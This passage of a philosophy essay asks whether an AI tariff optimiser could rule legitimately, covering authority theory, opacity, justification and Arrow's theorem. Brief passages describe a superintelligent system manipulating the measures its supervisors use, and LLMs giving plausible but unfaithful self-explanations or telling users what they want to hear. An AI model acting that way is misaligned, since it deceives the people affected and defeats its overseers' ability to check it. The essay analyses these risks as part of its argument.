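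Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find a similar mistake in research on automated decisions about bail, hiring and the like. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's three questions about who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness are measures of how well someone uses power, but they don't explain why that person should have it. Some critics argue that automated systems lack legitimacy because they make too many errors. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that this suggests an accurate system would be legitimate, so the critics would have no objection left once engineers fixed the errors.

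Their example is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You would manage the money better and in the friend's interest, but that does not entitle you to take it over. The example is persuasive partly because the money belongs to the friend. But nobody owns a country's steel tariff, and whoever sets it will affect people who disagree. Someone has to decide for everyone, so a defender of the machine can fairly ask why the decider shouldn't be whoever decides best.

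Estlund answers that political power needs a justification that no qualified person could reject. "Qualified" excludes people who are crazy or vicious, but not people who are reasonable and mistaken. He defended this test against the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine, where they discussed whether economists should get extra votes. Estlund argued that a reasonable citizen might suspect economists, or graduates in general, of biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. He did not say that the suspicion was correct, but he thought it was enough to defeat the justification because it was not unreasonable given the history of such claims.

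People choose a tariff machine's economic model, its data and the tests it has to pass, even though the machine itself belongs to no social class. Suppose most of these people work in rich countries. The government of a poor country could respect their skill and still suspect that the machine undervalues small farms, which leave few records in trade data. If the suspicion is reasonable, even if it is false, the machine's expertise is not a justification the government has to accept.

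Caplan disagreed in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), answering that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming the democracy it is meant to defend. He has a point, since reasonable people can object to majority rule too. Estlund's defence is that majority rule doesn't require anyone to accept that some other group has better judgment, so there is less to object to. He also wants a democratic procedure to produce better results than tossing a coin.

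Estlund's argument does not permanently exclude machines. Hardly anyone objects to relying on astronomers' software for the date of the next eclipse, and a machine's forecast of steel prices could eventually become as uncontroversial. It is much harder to imagine every reasonable person accepting a machine's judgment that cheaper cars are worth ruining a mill town.

### Authority as a service

Instrumentalists answer Estlund's question by saying that getting the best results makes you boss. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that a form of government is legitimate when it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative. He argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. A voter who supports a steel tariff, for example, helps decide whether a foreign factory closes. If the tariff does much more harm than good,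 it is hard to see why the voter's wish to take part should outweigh that harm.

Instrumentalism does not automatically favour the machine, because the results include everything that follows from using it. People might lose the habit of thinking about public questions, or a company might abuse its control of the software. Danaher worries instead that if only outcomes matter, an inquiry could justifiably mistreat witnesses whenever this made its findings more accurate. He acknowledges that an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering as an outcome, but he prefers to judge procedures and outcomes together. He also objects to a process that treats everyone respectfully but leads to disaster.

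Joseph Raz tried to explain how good results could create a duty to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. Under what he calls the normal justification condition, people must act better on reasons they already have by following the authority than by following their own judgment. Under the independence condition, it must be more important for people to act on the right reasons than to decide for themselves. Raz also thinks an authority should base its orders on the reasons that apply to the people it directs.

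When all this holds, the order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. A ship's captain who takes on a harbour pilot wants to avoid the rocks, and the pilot knows where they are. A captain who reconsidered every instruction would lose the benefit of having a pilot.

Raz's account fits machines well, because a good record can be enough to justify authority without an explanation. It also gives governments a reason to limit their own choices. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, each region gained by raising its own tariffs, but all of them ended up poorer when they all did so. A government that wants prosperity could do better by obeying a common planner than by doing whatever looked best for itself at the time.

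But the answer can differ between countries. The planner that set both tariffs and subsidies left India slightly poorer than it was in 2017, though a trade war would have left it much poorer. India's government therefore does better by obeying the planner if the alternative is a trade war, but worse if the alternative is keeping the 2017 tariffs. On Raz's account, the planner might therefore have authority over China but not over India, or over India only while a trade war threatens. Raz accepts that authority can vary between people in this way, but a treaty would be hard to run if its members moved in and out of the machine's authority as their circumstances changed.

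People must also be able to find out whether an authority meets the conditions. Placani (2021) gives reasons to doubt that authorities can satisfy this requirement, known as knowability. The obvious way to check a tariff machine is to look at its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI, but sees two difficulties. The machine's tariffs would change the world economy, so nobody could observe what would have happened without them. And a system far more capable than its supervisors could anticipate and influence the measures they use to judge it. If the supervisors looked for better measures, they might need the machine's help to identify them.

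People manage to judge central banks without seeing what would have happened under another policy, so a tariff machine's record may also have some value as evidence. Countries could learn more if a treaty let the machine set tariffs on a randomly chosen half of all products, although the comparison would be imperfect because a tariff on one product affects the markets for others. Doctors are in a much better position to judge a machine. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar notes that they can measure the accuracy of its guidance in randomised trials, which is partly why they might tolerate guidance that nobody can explain. He doubts that the same reasoning applies to many other uses of power.

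The danger that a machine would manipulate its own record applies mainly to superintelligent systems, meaning ones that far exceed human abilities. An optimiser like DL-opt poses little such danger because a rival team can rerun it on a laptop.

Raz's independence condition reserves some decisions for people themselves. The usual examples are personal, such as whom to marry or befriend. A matchmaking program with a perfect record would still have no authority to make anyone marry. No individual has a claim to set a tariff alone, but a country might have decisions of this kind, such as whether to keep a farming region alive if that makes food more expensive. Its people could reasonably prefer to make that decision themselves, even if they would make it badly and a machine would make it well. Raz wrote the condition with individuals in mind, and extending it to countries is most plausible where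 citizens really do decide together. A dictator who invokes national independence against the machine is mainly protecting their own power.

### The value of an equal say

Other philosophers think that an equal say has value whatever the results. Thomas Christiano notes that people's interests conflict and that everyone tends to judge from their own experience. He concludes, in Rost's summary, that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. People can easily see that they each have one vote, but even if a machine gave everyone's interests equal weight, people who could not check the calculation would not know. Wang and colleagues' planner weighted regions by income, and few Indian citizens could have discovered that from a list of tariff rates.

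Niko Kolodny is concerned with social rank. If a lord has power over his neighbours' laws and they have none over his, he is their superior even if he rules kindly. Giving everyone equal influence prevents this. The benefit is equal standing among citizens, which they have even when they make poor laws.

Sætra replies that few citizens have much influence now. In an electorate of fifty million, one vote almost never decides anything, and officials settle most of the details of trade treaties. But Kolodny's argument is about equal influence, and a tiny share can still be an equal one. Lobbyists and donors do have more than their share, which is a failing, but on Kolodny's view it is a reason to limit their influence rather than to remove everyone else's.

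Danaher argues, about the related problem of transparency, that a fault in present governments does not excuse a worse version of it in machines. Sætra answers that he would count it as progress if policy improved and political life were otherwise no worse, even if the result were not ideal. That would be progress, but political life gets worse if people lose the power to vote out whoever sets the tariffs.

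Obeying a machine may not be bad in the same way as obeying a lord. A drought can ruin people without humiliating them. If no person controls the machine, it makes no one superior to anyone else, and everyone is, in Sætra's words, "equally deprived" of a part in making policy. On Kolodny's reasoning, rule by a magical box might even be better than rule by a benevolent king.

Real machines have owners, however, and whoever can rewrite the tariff formula has a lord's power over everyone who lives under it, though that power is harder to see. Even an ownerless machine would leave people without self-government, because a tariff, unlike a drought, is something a community could have decided. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that people cannot be collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so.

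On Pettit's account, someone dominates you if they could interfere in your life as they please, even if they never do. Rost applies this to superintelligence and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would be a source of domination if people had no effective way to contest what it did. This seems right for a system that could pursue aims of its own. But an optimiser that maximises whatever formula the treaty's members give it is more like a tool, and the concern there is domination by the people who control it.

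### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in a November article for the news site Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. On this view, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

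As the comparison suggests, refusing to hand over a decision can harm others. A bad driver endangers pedestrians, and a government that insists on its own bad tariffs can put foreigners out of work. But passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that it should not hit anything, whereas the treaty's members disagree about what policy should achieve.

Rival executives objected to the whole idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control and voice was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times.

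Altman had gone further in an interview described in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. He said the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency, but not a serious loss of control to AI. He was defending light regulation, but the same reasoning applies to government by machine, and it has the merit of allowing for the possibility that keeping people in charge could lead to some worse outcomes.

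Amodei denied wanting anyone to surrender their free will. In his reply, a post quoted by NDTV Profit, he puts legitimacy and self-determination above better or faster decisions. Mills also quotes an earlier remark by Amodei that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei says that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to AI, but parts of the traditional case do not. For example, autocrats often enrich their families, and that objection doesn't apply to a machine. Amodei relies on the part that does apply, that people should govern themselves. He says that society should "never" trade self-determination for efficiency or security. An instrumentalist would ask whether he would hold to this even if ministers' tariffs kept causing famines that a machine would prevent. In that case, it would be hard to insist on leaving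 the ministers in charge.

Stone and Mittelstadt suggest a way out of this difficulty. Good results can excuse a particular use of power without giving anyone a general right to it. The government of apartheid South Africa was illegitimate, yet it was permissible for it to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, it might be right to use the machine's tariffs to prevent a famine even though the machine had no right to rule.

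The executives disagree less than their exchange suggests. Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's post describes his own opinions, so it doesn't contradict what the report said about his employees.

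Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that Amodei has skipped the question of whether to build such powerful AI at all. A legitimate democratic process would begin there, and nobody has voted on it. This is a fair point about the companies, but it would not help a treaty's members decide what to do with a machine that already existed.

Competition might also lead people to hand decisions to machines, whether or not they think the machines have any right to make them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* a company whose AI does almost everything better than people do. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a powerful incentive to stop intervening. Governments could face similar pressure over tariffs. If one group of countries let a machine revise its rates every week, ministers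 elsewhere who took a year to respond would have a strong reason to install one too.

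## Must people be able to understand and take part in decisions that bind them?

A government that used a machine to set tariffs so it could keep up with its rivals would still have to justify a rate change to the steelworkers who lost their jobs because of it. If ministers could say only that the machine had a good record, the workers could not challenge the reasoning behind the change. Some philosophers think a procedure that leaves people in this position cannot legitimately bind them, even if its decisions are good.

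### Danaher's argument

Danaher sets out the objection in three steps:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. The more a procedure relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The opacity concern is that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. It differs from what Danaher calls the hiddenness concern, the more familiar privacy complaint that companies and governments secretly collect and use people's data. A decision could be opaque even if people had willingly handed over all the data. A tariff machine would rely mostly on customs records and company accounts, so it might do little harm to anyone's privacy and still be thoroughly opaque.

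Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People have traditionally stored similar items together, so anyone looking for a novel could start with the books. Under Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, software gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whichever shelf has room, so a kettle might sit beside a dictionary. This wastes less and fills orders faster. The workers understand the system's purpose, but they cannot find anything until the software plots a route for them.

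Danaher fears that public decisions could go the same way, through a series of steps that each seem sensible. In the tariff case, the machine's first list of rates might resemble the one ministers had negotiated, and officials could explain the differences. Twenty years later, those officials would have retired, and there might be nobody left who could explain the duty on ceramic tiles.

People could try to resist such systems, but Danaher doubts they would succeed everywhere, or that they should want to. The technology is already widespread and easy to overlook. It also does a lot of good, such as helping understaffed tax offices find evaders. Software might even treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious prejudices do, although programmers can build the same prejudices into it.

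He is not much more hopeful about keeping the systems and restoring people's understanding. A right to human review achieves little if the reviewer is in the same position as the minister with eight thousand tariff rates. If only specialists can follow the calculation, they become the new rulers. Drugs or implants might make more people as clever as the cleverest humans, but even those people might not understand the systems. Some technologists want citizens to record officials with wearable cameras, which would give citizens more data without helping them interpret it.

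Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to make sense of official decisions, but people would then depend on whoever built it. He adds that in chess teams of a person and a computer, top players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. He concludes that human review combined with some form of enhancement might work, but doubts the enhancement would arrive in time. AI assistants are now available, and anyone can paste a list of tariffs into a chatbot and ask what it means.

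### How much do people need to understand?

Few voters could explain how a trade treaty determines a car's country of origin, or how a central bank's model forecasts inflation. If legitimacy required this, hardly any modern government would be legitimate. Danaher replies that our dependence on experts is a compromise, and that we should do better if we can. He thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a system's decisions, not just know what the system is for and that it usually works. He doesn't expect them to follow every calculation.

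A central bank can come close to this standard even for voters who never look at its model. It can publish its inflation target and its reasons for raising interest rates, and its governor can answer questions from elected politicians. Outside economists can say publicly that the bank has made a mistake. Voters can understand the reasons while the bank's critics check the calculations. Danaher's first premise is plausible if it requires only this, but a machine could then meet the requirement too.

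Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, also begins with Danaher's argument, but takes into account how much we can expect voters and policymakers to know. He finds that the threat to legitimacy has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithmic support. The limits of human knowledge make the choice harder, because a minister who sets tariffs without understanding trade may also be unable to give a good reason for them.

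The second premise is doubtful as a general claim about algorithms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that critics often overstate technical opacity, since the owners of even the most opaque algorithm can disclose a great deal about it. Much of the opacity is deliberate, and owners defend it by claiming trade secrets or warning that people would game a system they understood. Danaher lists secrecy as one obstacle to understanding, alongside machine learning and the complicated mix of older programs that a new one has to work with. A treaty's members could remove the obstacle of secrecy by refusing to buy a machine with secret workings.

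If the tariff formula gave extra weight to job losses, every government would have a reason to exaggerate the number of jobs at risk. But governments can already exaggerate when they negotiate, and it would be easier to catch them if the treaty body published everyone's figures.

An optimiser like DL-opt, the tariff program described earlier, may be easier to understand than the negotiations it would replace, because a critic can change one tariff and run the program again, whereas nobody can rerun a negotiation. A machine built from a large neural network would be much harder to examine, so the second premise is true of only some tariff machines. The loss of participation is harder to avoid, because ministers would no longer negotiate the rates. People would have to take part mainly by arguing about the formula.

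### When a machine explains itself

A language model could write a fluent paragraph about every tariff, in any language and at any level of difficulty, but the paragraph might not accurately explain the decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model made its decision, from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. A steelworker who receives a plausible but false explanation will waste effort arguing against a reason that played no part in the decision.

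*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own behavior are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that models may tell users what they want to hear. These explanations are also hard to test, because a model can give a different answer and a different explanation when asked the same question again.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided some of these problems by testing whether an explanation helps to predict what a model will do next. They had 18 models make simple binary judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain each one. Five other models then predicted the original model's judgment on a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without.

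If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. In the experiment, this figure ranged from 11% to 37%. Models also explained their own answers better than other models did, even stronger ones, which suggests that they have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

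But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

It is unclear whether bigger models will solve this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to say what change to a text would alter their own verdict on it, and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often they were right. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved with size in both families of open models they tested, but they found no clear trend among the commercial ones. Those models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better. About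 7% of explanations from the leading models in the experiment were typically still highly misleading. At that rate, a list of 8,000 tariffs would come with 560 highly misleading explanations. The real number could be very different, since choosing tariffs is nothing like diagnosing heart disease, but somebody would have to check.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) suggests how to test whether a model's stated reason affects its choice. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, and named something missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about a third of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model to choose again. In one set of tests, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence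 did, but the other tests did not consistently show the same result.

A treaty body could test its tariff machine in the same way. To check a chatbot's explanation that the duty on tiles had risen to protect jobs, officials could remove jobs from the formula, run the optimiser again and see whether the duty fell. The explanation would then be a hypothesis about the machine that anyone with a copy of the program could test.

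Ministers also give reasons that are not their real ones, but a public reason can restrain even a politician who never believed it. If a minister defends a steel tariff by saying that towns need time to adjust, the makers of ceramic tiles can demand the same treatment the following year. GPT-5.2, by contrast, did not keep to its principle when asked a second question, and nobody could hold it to that principle.

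### Is opacity wrong in itself?

The philosopher Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies the matter. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their obligations to the public. But algorithms do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense. The standards we use for human rulers therefore apply to algorithms with less force, and critics of algocracy need a different argument.

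The first half of this seems right, and a Dutch case fits it. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) describes how a court in The Hague ruled against a system that the Netherlands used to detect welfare fraud. The system interfered with people's private lives, and it was not transparent or predictable enough for that interference to be lawful. The secrecy mattered because people could not contest the state's interference when they could not see how the system worked. A system that decides where a warehouse stores its goods can be opaque without putting anyone's rights at stake.

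*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes the opposite view, that opacity is itself a defect of legitimacy. But the paper takes legitimacy to depend on whether people can recognise power as rightfully exercised, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to the right to rule. Since legitimacy in this sense depends on people's recognition, we should expect opacity to damage it directly.

The second half of Volkov's argument is weaker when applied to the tariff case, because the governments that install the machine owe people an explanation even if the machine does not. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. A minister who hands a decision to a machine still has these duties, just as an employer who buys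 a dangerous robot is still bound by safety law.

Volkov's argument is more troubling when applied to a machine that no one controls, because there would be no minister to blame. Yet it would be odd if a ruler gained authority by being unable to owe its subjects anything. Volkov does not draw that conclusion, and asks for new arguments against algocracy. One such argument might be that a right to rule comes with duties to the ruled, so something that cannot have duties cannot have that right.

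### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman and two co-authors say more precisely what governments owe. They start from Christiano's view that people must be able to see that institutions treat them as equals, and derive a publicity requirement: officials must have reasons that connect a decision to the law and the facts of the case, and the people concerned must have access to those reasons.

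A judge who convicts by tossing a coin fails the first part, even if the defendant is guilty. So do police who fine the owner of a sports car because people with sports cars often speed. Beckman and his co-authors worry that machine learning does something similar, because it classifies people by their resemblance to others. They were writing about courts and agencies, which apply the law to individuals. A tariff applies to everyone who imports the product, but it can also rest on a mere pattern. If a machine raised the duty on toys only because countries with high toy tariffs had tended to grow faster, toy importers could fairly ask for evidence that the tariffs had caused the growth.

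Not every step in a decision needs a reason that people can inspect. A police officer who matches a driver to the photo on a licence rarely explains how, and it is no worse if a camera does the matching. Beckman and his co-authors conclude that opaque software can be legitimate if the institutions around it are public and give reasons. Officials must openly justify introducing it, and appeals must not go to another machine.

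Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, goes further in shifting attention from single decisions to the whole system. Explaining something means showing why it happened, whereas justifying it means showing why it was right by some standard. Pamuk thinks the usual proposals for explaining algorithms leave people dependent on somebody else. One is to tell people what they could have done differently. A carmaker might learn, for example, that it would have paid less duty if it had bought its steel from a treaty member. That is useful, but it gives whoever runs the system more influence over the carmaker and leaves the rule unquestioned. Another proposal is to publish the system's inner workings, which mainly empowers the experts who can read them.

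Pamuk wants officials to justify three things instead: what they set the system up to maximise, how they trained it and how well it meets that goal, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. They should appeal to standards that people have settled through politics, and people should be able to question the officials and punish them for bad answers.

In 2020, the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid-19, and an algorithm assigned grades based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. An explanation of one student's grade would not have revealed this pattern. But the government had said it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could trace the unfairness to those choices. They protested, and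 two senior officials lost their jobs. Pamuk points out that the algorithm had broken no law, so a purely legal standard would not have covered what people were angry about.

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) sets a higher standard, which Pamuk describes as justification by values that nobody can reasonably reject. Pamuk objects that this leaves too little for people to decide through politics. The standard would also be very hard to meet in the tariff case, because the treaty's members could reasonably reject almost any way of weighing farmers' interests against car buyers'. Binns also makes the more practical point that having to give public reasons forces officials to spell out a system's goals.

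Justifying the whole system doesn't replace explaining particular decisions. An importer who has paid the wrong duty because someone mistook steel pipe for machine parts needs to know what happened to that shipment. A government can also offer an attractive justification that doesn't match the formula it uses. A journalist could see that the "reciprocal" American tariffs of April 2025 were really based on trade deficits, because the arithmetic was simple. To check a more complicated formula, the public would need the experts whom Pamuk distrusts, preferably several groups with different funders.

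### Shortcuts

Under all these proposals, most people could still be left watching others decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, accept the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. They can defer to others, as everyone does in a large society, but deference becomes blind when they have to accept a decision without any chance to think it over and contest it. Lafont calls political arrangements that expect blind deference "shortcuts".

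Rule by experts can be one such shortcut, and so can majority voting if the minority simply has to give way. Lafont also counts randomly chosen citizens' panels, though many reformers see them as a remedy for rule by experts. Suppose a panel of 150 people spent a weekend studying the tariff formula and approved it. Everyone else would have missed the discussion that persuaded the panel and would have to take its verdict on trust.

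Nardine Alnemr, who studies democratic deliberation, adds algorithms to the list. One of Alnemr's examples is "robodebt", an automated system that the Australian government used from 2016 to claim back welfare payments. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it often calculated that people with irregular work had been overpaid. The government eventually settled a class action for about A$1.2 billion. A parliamentary inquiry linked the harm to the exclusion of the people affected from the system's design. The mistake didn't require advanced technology, and casual workers could have pointed it out at once because they knew their wages varied during the year.

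A right to an explanation would not satisfy Alnemr. European data protection law lets individuals challenge certain automated decisions, but it gives the public no say over whether to automate them. Alnemr also criticises two British citizens' juries of 2019, which considered how to balance AI's performance against its transparency. Experts had set that agenda, and the juries could not decide whether algorithms should make such decisions at all.

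The political theorist Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that blind deference is a matter of degree, and that arrangements should be judged by how much of it they require. This seems a sensible correction. Letting software decide which potholes to fill first requires very little, though Alnemr worries that even this reduces people's contact with public officials. If the member countries of a treaty published a draft formula, each held hearings on it and reopened it together every few years, the treaty would require much less blind deference than one that relied on people trusting the machine's record.

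### What to publish with a tariff

Suppose the machine cut a country's steel tariff from 10% to 4%. A justification that met these demands would have to contain:

1. **The goal.** It would give the formula in ordinary words, including whose losses count for how much, and say who chose it and why they rejected the main alternatives.
2. **The expected effects.** It would say who should gain and lose, where and in which years, how uncertain the forecast is, and how accurate earlier forecasts proved to be.
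3. **The nearest alternatives.** It would show what would happen if the tariff fell over ten years, for example, or if the formula ruled out making any member country poorer.
4. **The means of checking.** Independent teams would need the program and the data, so that they could confirm that 4% really follows from the formula.
5. **The people responsible.** It would name the officials who answer for the tariff, and explain how to challenge it before a body of human beings with the power to change it.

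Nobody would read eight thousand such documents. The treaty body could justify the formula once, publish the effects for whole industries, and write a separate justification wherever a tariff changed sharply or threatened a particular town. A steelworker who read the justification for steel might still think the tariff cut was wrong, but could say whether the mistake was in the forecast or in the low value the formula placed on a lost job, and would know which official to tell.

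## Can an optimiser settle a disagreement about values?

Suppose the steelworker accepts the machine's entire forecast and objects only to how little weight its formula gives a lost job. One might hope that a very intelligent system could discover the correct weight, or combine everyone's opinions about it so fairly that nobody would have grounds to complain.

### One forecast and three tariffs

Suppose a tariff affects three equally large groups: domestic consumers, domestic workers in industries that compete with imports, and foreign workers. Everyone accepts the same forecast of how three policies would change each group's average yearly income, in hundreds of dollars.

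| Policy | Home consumers | Home workers | Workers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 6 | −5 | 6 |
| Moderate tariff | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| High tariff | −3 | 4 | −4 |

A treaty body that wants the highest total income adds up each row and chooses free trade. If it wants to protect whichever group does worst, it compares the lowest number in each row and chooses the moderate tariff. A government that counts only its own residents, and gives a dollar three times as much weight when it goes to a home worker, would choose the high tariff.

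| Objective | Free trade | Moderate tariff | High tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all three groups | **7** | 4 | −3 |
| Result for the worst-off group | −5 | **0** | −4 |
| Home residents only, workers counted three times | −9 | 2 | **9** |

The forecast is the same each time, so the outcome depends on the objective, and a more powerful optimiser would only produce the same three answers faster.

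The choice can depend on a single number. Suppose the treaty's members agree to count all three groups and disagree only about how much extra weight home workers should get. Free trade wins if the weight is below 1.6, the moderate tariff between 1.6 and 2.75, and the high tariff above that. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 1.7 therefore replaces free trade with the moderate tariff, which is worth $500 a year to every home worker, but few ministers have an opinion about which of those weights is right.

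Ossa and Redding (2026) make the same point about real policy in *The Economics of Tariffs*, where they argue that the case for taxing trade to redistribute income depends on the weights policymakers give to different groups. Some economists try to avoid weights by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Under free trade they could. If home consumers and workers abroad each gave 3 to home workers, the result (3, 1, 3) would be better for everyone than the moderate tariff. But Ossa and Redding add that this compensation does not usually happen. Without it, calling free trade efficient does not help the home workers, who are still $500 poorer.

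### Values without a common measure

Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin doubt that a lost job has a correct weight, even an undiscovered one. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) objected that grading all values on one scale turns moral decision into "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". His evidence was ordinary experience, in which people have to choose between things that are each valuable for their own sake. Making the right choice does not cancel the loss. If a country accepts higher food prices to keep its villages alive, its people still pay more for food, even if the decision was right.

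But the feeling of loss is weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports the philosopher James Griffin's reply that people can miss what they gave up even when they clearly preferred what they chose. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla, for example, may still miss having chocolate.

Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would then be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The same could be true of policies. Suppose neither cheaper food nor preserving a farming region seems better for a country. If the two were exactly equal, saving each household another ten dollars a year on food would settle the matter, which many people would find absurd.

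An objective function cannot represent two policies as incommensurable, because it gives each one a number, and one of two numbers is always higher unless they are equal. If cheaper food and the farming region really are incommensurable, whoever writes the formula has to invent a ranking.

Philosophers have offered other explanations of Raz's example. One is that the careers do have a ranking but we know too little to see it. This explanation would give the most support to using a tariff machine, since a more intelligent system might find the ranking, although people would still need some reason to believe its answer. Another is that "better" is vague, like "bald". In that case greater intelligence would not help, just as it could not find the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

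Ruth Chang thinks some options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. When two options are on a par, she argues, people can commit themselves to one, which gives them a new reason to stick with it. If a nation can do this too, it partly decides what kind of country to be when it chooses between cheap food and its villages. A machine could pick one of the two, but whether its pick would commit the country depends on whether the machine had the right to choose for it.

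Defenders of the machine can fairly reply that every policy implies a trade-off anyway. If a tariff costs shoppers $50 million a year and saves 500 jobs, ministers have paid $100,000 a year for each job, whether or not they admit it. If they also reject a tariff that would save jobs at $40,000 each, they could have saved more jobs for the same money. Refusing to compare values can even leave people worse off by their own standards. Someone who sees no ranking between law and music might leave a job in law for one in music, then return to a worse job in law than the one they left. A government that won't weigh support for farms against lower food prices could likewise spend years switching between policies and end up with a worse version of the one it started with.

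This is a real advantage of fixed weights, and pluralists should admit it. But the reply only shows that ministers ought to be consistent. They could consistently pay $40,000 for a job, or $100,000. The price implied by their past decisions does not establish what a job is worth.

### Arrow's theorem

The treaty's members could give the machine their rankings of the options and have it combine them, instead of looking for the correct weights. Suppose three equally large blocs of countries are considering three draft treaties, each with a different priority (growth, the climate or equality).

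| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich exporters | Growth | Climate | Equality |
| Low-lying countries | Climate | Equality | Growth |
| Poor inland countries | Equality | Growth | Climate |

The growth treaty beats the climate treaty, because the exporters and the inland countries both prefer it. The climate treaty beats the equality treaty by two blocs to one, and the equality treaty beats the growth treaty by the same margin. So a majority would replace whichever treaty the members adopted. If they hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining treaty in the second, whoever sets the order decides the result. For example, if the first vote is between growth and climate, growth wins and then loses to equality.

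The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of people into one collective ranking:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
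2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else prefers.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

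Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

The theorem applies to elections and parliaments as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to prefer either ministers or a machine. Extra computing power does not help, because the conditions contradict one another. A machine that ignored people's preferences and imposed its own fixed ranking would never produce a cycle, but it would violate weak Pareto whenever everyone preferred one option to another and the machine ranked them the other way round.

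Groups can still make sensible decisions despite the theorem, because many disagreements never produce a cycle. The tariff example is one of them. If each group votes for its own income, home consumers and workers abroad both rank free trade first, the moderate tariff second and the high tariff last. They outvote the home workers on every pair, so the majority's ranking has no cycle. The objectives in that example still conflict, because they count the groups' gains and losses differently.

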